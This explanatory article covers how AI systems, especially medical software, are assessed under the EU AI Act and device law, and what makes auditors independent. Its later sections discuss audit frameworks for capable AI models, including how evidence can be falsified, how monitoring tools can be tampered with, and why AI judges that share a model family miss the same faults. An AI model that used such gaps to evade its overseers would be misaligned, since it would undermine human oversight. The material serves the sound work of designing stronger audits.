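# Independent evaluation of AI systems against legal requirements, with special attention to medical uses

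## What it means to check an AI system against the law

Some laws require a check on an AI system before anyone may sell or use it. For example, a hospital may want to buy software that marks chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or a tumour and moves those patients up the radiologist's queue. In the European Union, the maker may sell this software only if it meets certain legal requirements. The maker's own engineers help decide whether it does, and a private assessment firm probably does too. The hospital will want to run its own trial before paying, and a public inspector may check the software years later. These people look at different evidence, and their conclusions have very different legal consequences. Independent evaluation is the part of this work done by people outside the maker's control.

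Two EU laws are relevant to the case. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every sector and places its strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Those requirements do not yet apply to the X-ray software. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

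The following terms come from the statute, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name; device law uses the term "manufacturer". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, here the hospital. The provider also defines the intended purpose, which is the use and conditions of use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose determines what the checks cover. If the provider describes its software as a tool for adults, every check concerns adults, and a hospital that runs it on children is using it in a way that no one has assessed.

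### Who checks, against what, and with what effect

People who work on AI use five words for checking, often loosely. Three questions separate them.

| Activity | Who checks | Against what | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone: the provider, a hospital, a university, a public institute | Whatever measure the tester picks, such as the share of collapsed lungs found | None by itself, though the results can serve as evidence |
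| Audit | Internal auditors, a customer or an outside firm | Stated criteria: a law, a standard, a company policy | Whatever the law or contract behind the audit provides, which may be nothing |
| Conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product | The legal requirements for that product | The provider may not lawfully sell without it |
| Certification | An outside body | A standard or a legal requirement | Ranges from a compulsory step before sale to none at all |
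| Market surveillance | A public authority | The law, applied to products already on sale | The authority can order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall |

Even an excellent evaluation may have no legal effect. If a university team runs the X-ray software on ten thousand archived images and publishes the error rates, the company may add the paper to its file and a worried authority may read it, but the team cannot approve the software for sale or ban it. An audit differs from an evaluation in method as well as legal standing. Auditors compare evidence, often documents, logs and interviews, with criteria set in advance, and they may never run the software.

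The central legal term is conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, takes the general definition from a 2008 EU regulation: demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The AI Act's definition is narrower and covers only the requirements for high-risk systems. Although the Act defines a conformity assessment body as a third party, an assessment need not involve one, and in many cases the provider carries out the whole procedure alone.

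The AI Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system" before it goes on the market. In context, "independent" describes the data, which developers keep separate from the data they used to train and tune the system. The provider's own staff can still run the test.

Market surveillance happens last. Its inspectors act under public authority, so they need no contract with the provider. If they find that the X-ray software misses tumours it should catch, they can have it withdrawn from sale or use, whatever certificates the company holds.

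### First, second and third parties

Assessment professionals classify checks by the checker's relation to the product. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product, typically a buyer, examines it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, though it is harder to say what makes an evaluator independent in practice than this definition suggests.

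The hospital's trial on its own X-rays is a second-party check, even if the hospital pays a consultancy to run it, because the consultancy acts for the buyer. The trial can be the most useful evidence the hospital gets, since it involves the hospital's own scanners and patients, but it does not replace the procedure the law requires of the provider.

A third-party check does not necessarily carry more legal weight than a first-party one. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, follow an internal control procedure that involves no outside body. For that software, the law requires only a first-party check before sale, and a third-party study by a university has no formal standing. So even if a product "has passed independent testing", that testing may not count in law.

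### The thing under examination

Checkers can also differ over whether they are examining a model or a whole system. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as an image into a score for "collapsed lung". The system is what the hospital installs, which includes the model, the code that crops and rescales the image, the threshold above which a score raises a flag, the screen the radiologist looks at, and the instructions.

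This matters because changing the threshold alone can mean that a hospital buys a quite different product, even though the model is the same. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. With a low threshold, the system might catch 19 of them and raise 150 false alarms, while with a high threshold it might catch 14 and raise 20 false alarms.

The AI Act takes the same approach. Its definition of conformity assessment covers high-risk AI *systems*. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products, fall under a separate chapter with its own duties. A large language model can therefore be part of a product that drafts radiology reports without having gone through a conformity assessment itself. The company that builds the product is a "downstream provider" and has to show that the finished system complies. High scores for the model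 alone on medical exam questions may help show this, but they don't measure what the company added.

A hospital can be a provider under the AI Act as well as a deployer. If its IT department connects a general-purpose model to the X-ray archive and the hospital uses the resulting system under its own name, it meets both definitions, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

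Some checks assess how a company manages AI rather than the product it sells. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers a company's AI management system, which includes its policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside certification body audits the company against the standard and issues a certificate. The certificate means the auditors found that the company manages AI in an orderly way, which gives some reason to expect that its staff will notice faults and correct them. A buyer who sees the certificate on the X-ray company's website may mistake it for proof that the software works, but the auditors have not measured how many tumours the software misses.

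A product test has the opposite weakness. It covers one version on one set of data and gives no assurance that the company will take the same care over the next version. EU law requires both kinds of evidence. When an outside body assesses a high-risk system under the AI Act's own procedure, it examines both the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. For AI in products such as medical devices, a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus now states expressly that the assessment must include the quality management system (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) add that a provider should be able to make this part of the quality system that product law already requires, so the X-ray company should not need two.

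An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically satisfy that requirement. Only harmonised standards, which are European standards with a special status under EU law, give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies published the first one for the AI Act in October 2026. It covers quality management and is a different document from ISO/IEC 42001.

### How EU product law works

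The AI Act takes its regulatory approach from EU law on toys, lifts and machinery. Legislators write the requirements as aims, and technical standards supply the detail. For instance, the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A provider may meet the aims without following the standards, but it must then justify its own method.

In outline, the X-ray company works out which requirements apply, tests the software, and assembles technical documentation to show how the software meets them. It then goes through the conformity assessment that the law prescribes for its type of product. For diagnostic software, this usually involves a notified body, which is an organisation (usually private) that an EU member state has designated to carry out such assessments. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate.

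The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity. *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), describes this as a document in which the manufacturer or its representative states that the product meets all applicable EU requirements. An identifiable employee has to sign the document, which also gives that person's function. The declaration is the company's own statement, even where a notified body has issued a certificate.

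Finally, the AI Act defines the CE mark, which also appears on chargers and toys, as a marking by which the *provider* indicates conformity. It is not a seal of quality or a government stamp. The mark is commercially valuable because it gives access to the whole EU market. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*, a law firm's copy of the AI Act's preamble, member states should not put unjustified obstacles in the way of high-risk systems that comply and bear the mark. According to the firm's copy of the marking rule, *Article 48 CE Marking*, software without a box can carry a digital mark, but only if users can easily reach it through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means.

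Under *Article 48*, the letters of the CE mark are followed by the notified body's identification number if such a body was responsible for the assessment, so a mark without a number usually means that the provider assessed the product alone. A single mark can also cover several laws. In late 2026, a CE mark on X-ray software indicates compliance with device law, but it does not yet show that the software meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because those do not apply to such products before August 2028.

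### Approval by a public authority

For medicines, by contrast, a company submits its evidence to a public authority, which reviews it and decides whether to approve the product. The United States handles most medical devices of moderate or high risk in a similar way. The company sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may not sell the device until the agency clears or approves it.

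Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the Act has no general system for a public authority to evaluate and authorise high-risk AI systems, and relies instead on standards, conformity assessment, the company's declaration of conformity and the CE mark. When a salesperson calls the X-ray software "EU-approved", the phrase therefore has no exact legal meaning. An American hospital can ask for the FDA's decision, while a European hospital can ask for the company's declaration and, where there is one, the notified body's certificate.

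Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. But a public authority that had to approve every high-risk system in every sector would need a large expert staff before the first product could go on sale, and the EU has already struggled to get standards and assessment bodies ready on time.

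The contrast is not absolute. A public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body when police or immigration authorities are to use certain biometric systems. The Digital Omnibus has also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for pre-market assessment of some high-risk systems, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, when the law requires a third party. The Commission must then have notified bodies do the testing on its behalf. A company can also try out a system under a regulator's supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary, controlled testing scheme. Ahern notes that a company does not leave the sandbox with a presumption that its system complies, even though the process resembles official vetting.

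### The main bodies

- The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and requests the standards that go with them, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.
- CEN and CENELEC write European technical standards, while ISO and IEC write international ones such as ISO/IEC 42001.
- A notifying authority is, in ERA's *Notifying authority*, the governmental or public body that designates assessment bodies and notifies them under EU product law.
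- A national accreditation body, of which each member state has one, assesses and monitors the private firms that carry out conformity assessments.
- Notified bodies carry out conformity assessments where EU law requires an outside assessor or where the provider chooses one.
- Market surveillance authorities, which are national, police products once they are on sale.
- The FDA reviews medical devices for the US market itself.
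- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the United Kingdom, where private "approved bodies" do much of the assessment before sale.

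## High-risk systems and who must assess them

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a company that builds an AI system must first determine whether the system is high-risk. "High-risk" is a legal category, and the company compares the system with descriptions in the law rather than measuring how likely it is to do harm. A system is high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of what people will use it for. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

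### Regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products including toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Under Article 6(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

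The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, defines a "safety component" as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The provider sets that purpose, but a component intended for something else is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

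The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with home heating. An AI system that tunes the flame in a gas appliance to save energy still counts as a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only learns when the household likes the heating on does not count, because the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. Two months after the draft, the Omnibus added much the same distinction to Article 6. It also keeps a product out of the high-risk category if the law requires outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference.

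The third-party assessment condition means that the AI Act takes its ranking of risks from other laws. Jacobs and colleagues object to this because most of those laws predate the Act, and their drafters did not have AI components in mind. If a product was simple enough for its maker to assess alone, adding an AI safety component does not make it high-risk, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices, including some in the riskier device classes, are also not classed as high-risk, because device law does not require an outside assessor for them.

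Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards in full. Read literally, such a law does not then "require" a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the system should count as high-risk anyway, because Article 43 has a special rule for these manufacturers that would be pointless if their systems were never high-risk. The European Commission takes the same view in its draft guidelines. The Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer may still skip the outside assessor, but only if it also applies harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A toy with an AI safety component can therefore be a high-risk system that no outside body has examined.

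### Listed uses

An AI system intended for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk whether or not any product law applies. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, an online guide to the Act, lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. In education, for instance, they include deciding on admissions and monitoring students during exams. A few entries concern health, such as those on access to healthcare.

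Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
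- it prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

Software that only finds duplicate job applications could qualify. No system qualifies if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before sale, enter the system in a public EU database, and give the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. Without the database, authorities would have trouble finding the providers that had claimed the exemption.

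### The procedures in Article 43

Once a system is high-risk, Article 43 determines who assesses it.

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric uses in Annex III, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometric uses in Annex III, in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
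| The other seven areas of Annex III | Annex VI (internal control) | The provider |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | The product law's own procedure, once legislators have written AI requirements into it | Whoever that law names |

Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and examines its technical documentation against the high-risk requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs the declaration of conformity, and no outsider sees the documentation unless an authority later asks for it.

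Assessment by a notified body is much more extensive. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the provider applies to a body of its choice, which examines its quality management system and technical documentation. The body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary. It may ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may look inside the trained model only after trying every other reasonable way to verify compliance.

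If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, the body must refuse and explain why in detail. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and may retest the system during them. This is much more scrutiny than a provider faces under internal control, but a notified body can still issue a certificate without running the system if it finds the provider's tests convincing.

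For products under Section A, the assessor that already examines the product also examines its AI. A system that is both a regulated product and a listed use follows the product procedure. Jacobs and colleagues showed that the original wording of Article 43 left a gap, because some product procedures cover the item but do not cover the maker's quality management. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus added quality management but dropped the rules on examining the AI system's technical documentation, so in some cases an assessor could have approved a product based on the company's paperwork about itself. The final text includes both quality management and the documentation rules, along with the periodic audits.

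### Three systems under the rules

The first example is a company that sells software for reading CVs and ranking applicants. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The company is unlikely to avoid the high-risk category by arguing that a human recruiter makes the final choice. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. In a draft example, the European Commission considers an agency whose caseworkers rely on a system that ranks candidates for vacancies. It concludes that the exemption is not available because the rankings bear directly on whom the agency refers to employers. Ranking applicants by their personal data also looks like profiling, which would rule out the exemption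 by itself. So the software is high-risk, and only the company that wrote it has to assess it before sale.

Whether a face recognition system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. *Annex III* lists remote biometric identification but not systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. It therefore covers cameras that compare everyone in a railway station with a watchlist, where the law permits them, but not an airport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photo. The provider of the station system can assess it alone only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the high-risk requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April 2026 that six of the main standards were still working drafts, with completion due at the end of the year. Unless the missing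 standards or specifications become available, the provider needs a notified body to assess the system, or a market surveillance authority acting as one if the police will use it.

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III where the Act can require an outside assessment, and that requirement no longer applies once a full set of standards exists and the provider follows it. At that point, no use listed in Annex III would need an outside assessor unless it was also a regulated product.

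A lift controller that uses AI to time the closing of the doors and detect obstacles is one of the European Commission's examples of a system that is a safety component because its failure can endanger people. A door that closes at the wrong moment can injure someone, so the controller counts as a safety component even if its maker describes it only as a way to move people efficiently. EU lift law already requires a notified body to assess a new lift. Both conditions of Article 6(1) are therefore met, and the body that assesses the lift will also have to assess the controller against the AI Act.

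A camera system that stops a factory robot when somebody walks into its cell would fall under a different law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators said they made the change because the two laws overlapped. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, including those on medical devices.

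This does not necessarily weaken protection for the worker in the robot cell. Jacobs and colleagues note that the Machinery Regulation already requires a third party to assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. Whether the protection will be equivalent depends on requirements that the Commission has not yet adopted.

### Why the dates moved

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, another law firm's note, gives the delays as sixteen and twelve months.

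In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's legislators blame the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply with broadly worded aims at high cost, with few official documents explaining how. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the rules to its own finding that standards and other support were ready. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can now plan for those dates, but the rules will start on schedule even if the standards are late again.

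If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027, for example, could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Software companies rarely leave a product unchanged that long, which limits the advantage, but the rule still gives them a reason to launch before the deadline. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

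### Notified bodies under the AI Act

A firm that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its member state. The authority checks and designates the firm, then officially informs the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

A notified body's designation covers only certain kinds of system. The Omnibus introduced one set of codes for products and uses and another for types of technology. To assess the lift controller, a body would need the code for AI under lift law and a technology code, such as the one for systems that process images and video. To assess the station cameras, it would need the code for remote biometric identification and the one for images and video. The only codes for listed uses are biometric, because the Act gives notified bodies no role in the other seven areas.

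Secondary sources give conflicting figures for how many bodies are designated under the AI Act. The authoritative source is the European Commission's list. According to the Commission's *Article 35* page, it must publish this list and keep it up to date, with each body's identification number and the activities for which it has been notified. A count has to rely on entries under the AI Act itself, because a body has the same identification number for all the EU laws it works under, so the number alone does not show that it may assess AI.

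Another source of confusion is that some bodies may assess AI systems without an AI Act designation. A body notified under a Section A product law, such as the one on lifts, can examine a product's AI if its notifying authority has already checked the body against certain of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. Such bodies must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, their interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying. A manufacturer that expects to need a certificate in August 2028 therefore has good reason to ask its usual assessor whether it has applied.

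### The dispute over self-assessment

Providers will therefore assess most kinds of listed system themselves before putting them on the market. The preamble to the AI Act justifies this for an initial phase on the grounds that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and listed uses carry different risks. A lift assessor can draw on decades of standards and accident reports, but nobody has a comparable record of certifying that hiring software treats applicants fairly. If the law had required certificates in all eight areas at once, providers would have had to wait for assessors who were still learning the job. The delays that led to the Omnibus lend this argument some support.

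The European Commission's Blue Guide on EU product law, however, which the Commission quotes in its draft guidelines, describes plain self-assessment as intended for products "of low complexity" that present a low risk for the public interest. That description is hard to apply to systems that the law calls high-risk and that their own developers often cannot fully explain. Internal control under the AI Act is arguably stricter than the ordinary version because the provider must also check its quality management system, but the provider carries out this check itself and has the same interest in a favourable answer.

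The prospect of being caught is supposed to keep the provider honest. The provider signs the declaration, authorities can fine it or order the product off the market, and injured people can sue. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE mark does not protect a company from product liability. This works tolerably well when failures are easy to see. A lift door that breaks someone's arm leaves a victim and an accident report. An applicant whom the software ranks too low gets the same rejection email as other rejected applicants, and any pattern of discrimination appears only when somebody compares thousands of applicants, using data that the employer and the provider hold. By this measure the Act's priorities are backwards, because it requires an outside assessor for the lift but not for the hiring software.

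A serious objection to requiring outside assessment is that assessors need a standard, and for fairness in hiring there is still little agreement on how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Jacobs and colleagues themselves warn that procedures designed to find defects in physical production may not find hazards to fundamental rights. A certificate issued without a good test could do harm if employers stopped asking questions because of it. This is a strong reason to develop the tests before making certificates compulsory, but no reason to think the provider's own judgement is better founded in the meantime.

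Jacobs and colleagues also object that internal control happens only once. They argue that a single inspection proves little when a system keeps learning or behaves in ways that are hard to predict, and they want continuing outside surveillance of the kind a notified body carries out. Providers do have to monitor their systems after sale and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but they make the initial judgement of whether a modification is substantial.

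Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies, or parts of it, to the other seven areas without a new law. It could, for example, require periodic outside audits of hiring software and leave the assessment before sale to the provider. Before acting, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Capacity is fairly easy to count, but to find out how well internal control works, someone independent has to re-examine a sample of systems that providers have passed. Authorities with the power to demand the files on those systems will not have any to request before December 2027.

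## What makes an evaluator independent

The case for outside evaluation depends on three premises: the provider gains from a favourable result, an outsider does not, and the outsider has the access and skill to find faults. An evaluator with no stake in a product will still find little without access to it. One with full access may find a fault but leave it out of the report if its income depends on the provider.

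### Why use an outsider

Providers want their systems to get good results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It describes pressure on their safety teams to narrow tests or sign off early so a product can launch on time. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of their doubts, so even an honest company may overlook something an outsider would question.

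The threat of lawsuits and lost customers may not give a provider enough reason to find faults before others do, contrary to the usual objection. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why. In the model, a vendor decides how open its product is to inspection and, separately, how much to spend on reducing harm. The buyer requires a minimum of openness, such as a set of documents, and then monitors the product in use. The harder it is to change supplier, the less the buyer gains from discovering a fault, and the less it monitors. Penalties that depend on detection follow only if someone produces evidence. The vendor therefore does best by supplying only the minimum of openness and reducing harm only as far as the risk of a penalty makes worthwhile.

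In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. If buyers are locked in and nobody has an independent right to audit, the vendor lowers it to 0.37. Easier switching brings it to 0.27, and adding a strong audit right brings it to zero. With these numbers, the audit right would be enough on its own. The figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that an audit yields evidence the vendor cannot suppress.

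Real auditors may not supply such evidence, because many are hired by the company they examine, which can replace them the next year. The best test of this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the trial involved 473 plants. In 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. The other plants kept the old system.

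Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from their fear of a second measurement. It also concerned emissions, which another team can measure again. Hiring software is harder to recheck because two competent auditors may disagree about what to measure. But misreporting by auditors does not justify leaving the check to the provider, who has an even stronger motive to misreport.

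The premise about access and skill is the weakest of the three. A provider's engineers have worked on the system for years, while an outsider may have three weeks and see only what the provider shows. Skilled people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models. But outsiders have the advantage of seeing several companies' products, so they can recognise in one a fault they met in another. A law or contract can also grant them access. Without it, they can still test a product as a customer would, but cannot say much about how the provider built it.

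### Six parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others, though people often use "independent" to mean only that the evaluator is a separate company. Six respects matter most.

The main financial concern is whether the evaluator can afford to lose the client. A fee that does not depend on the result is a minimum, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still be influenced by the hope of another contract. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees is considered a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of the most capable models could stay below such a limit, because there are so few companies to audit.

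Organisational independence depends on who can give the evaluator orders or influence its staff's careers. An internal audit department, even a conscientious one, answers to the same chief executive as the product team. Ties between separate firms are less obvious. An assessor that has advised the X-ray company on its quality system will later be examining its own advice, and an employee who hopes to join the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep consulting separate from auditing, and to observe waiting periods when they move between an audit firm and a company it audits.

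An evaluator also needs to choose the tests. Suppose the X-ray company supplies the test images and leaves out those from portable scanners, on which its software performs badly. The evaluator can calculate honestly and still report an error rate that is too low for a hospital that relies on portable scanners.

Access determines which claims an evaluator can check, and who learns the results depends on its freedom to publish. If a laboratory finds a fault and its contract forbids it to tell anyone but the company, it has in effect done private consulting. Some secrecy is reasonable, for instance to protect patient data or withhold details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and put its objections on record, but not veto the conclusions.

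The sixth part is newer and concerns the evaluator's own tools. Evaluators increasingly use language models to mark the output of other AI systems. If an evaluator marks a product's draft radiology reports with the same model that the product uses to write them, the evaluator may overlook the product's mistakes.

These parts can conflict. An academic team with its own grant can publish what it likes but may have no more access than any customer. A private evaluator may get much deeper access from the provider, but unless the law guarantees that access, the evaluator has to consider whether a harsh report will end it.

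### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose replacing the yes-or-no judgement with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) and for audits conducted by them.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
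|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, software and hosting | The system itself, whose own account is the evidence |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Some software or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company engages and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing a record before committing it to a protected log |
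| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and key checks follow fixed rules | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weak point. Under this rule, a regulator's own auditor would score 0 if it ran the provider's model on the provider's unverified account of events.

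The argument about shared tools rests on a short calculation. If the audited system and the auditor's AI tool each miss a certain fault with probability *p*, the probability that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 0.10 and no correlation, both miss the fault one time in a hundred. With perfect correlation, both miss it ten times in a hundred, as often as the system alone, so the audit adds nothing.

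Real tools fall in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both tools miss the fault about five times in a hundred. The estimate is rough because those judges were marking text, not auditing, but it suggests that buying a tool from another vendor solves only part of the problem. The top grade therefore requires some checks that use no trained model. For drafted radiology reports, a simple program could confirm that the draft names the same side of the body as the scan order.

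The paper then calculates how well different arrangements would work for an AI agent that checks invoices. An internal team with a tool from the agent's own model family and ordinary logs would catch and report 5.9 per cent of the missed faults in two classes, and none in two others that leave no trace in such logs. An outside firm that used the same model family on tamper-evident records would catch and report 8.9 per cent in its worst classes. An internal team with different tools and well-protected records would catch and report 51.6 per cent.

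Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that they chose the inputs and did not measure them. They assume that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90 per cent of what it finds, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent. Evidence from the Gujarat auditors suggests that 90 per cent is too high. But the ranking is fairly robust. An internal team with good tools would do worse than an outside firm with bad tools only if the team suppressed about nine-tenths of its findings, though a company that wants to hide something might suppress that many.

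The paper also appears to misapply its own scale. It gives a notified body grade 3 for control, which by its definition means that a third party appoints and pays the evaluator. But under the AI Act the provider chooses and pays its notified body, so by the same definition the body belongs at grade 2, despite its stronger rights of access.

Nor do the grades measure quality. A high grade on a badly designed audit, in the authors' words, "buys only well-attested irrelevance".

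### Access and assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that how much confidence an audit can justify depends mainly on access. Their four AI Assurance Levels apply to whole companies that build the most capable models, not to individual products.

| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
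| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, internal safety documents, interviews with staff | Months, $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data, staff and decisions | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
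| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it cannot test through queries. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. That result is useful, but it does not show that the system is safe. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. Auditors seriously address the possibility that the company is lying only at AAL-3 and above.

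The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. Their scale can also be used to check claims about ordinary products. An evaluator who tested the X-ray software through a web connection for two weeks had, at best, AAL-1 access, so the resulting report cannot support claims about how the company selects training data or handles complaints.

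### Who else could pay

At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use the models in high-stakes work, an industry levy, or some mixture of these as possible sources. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

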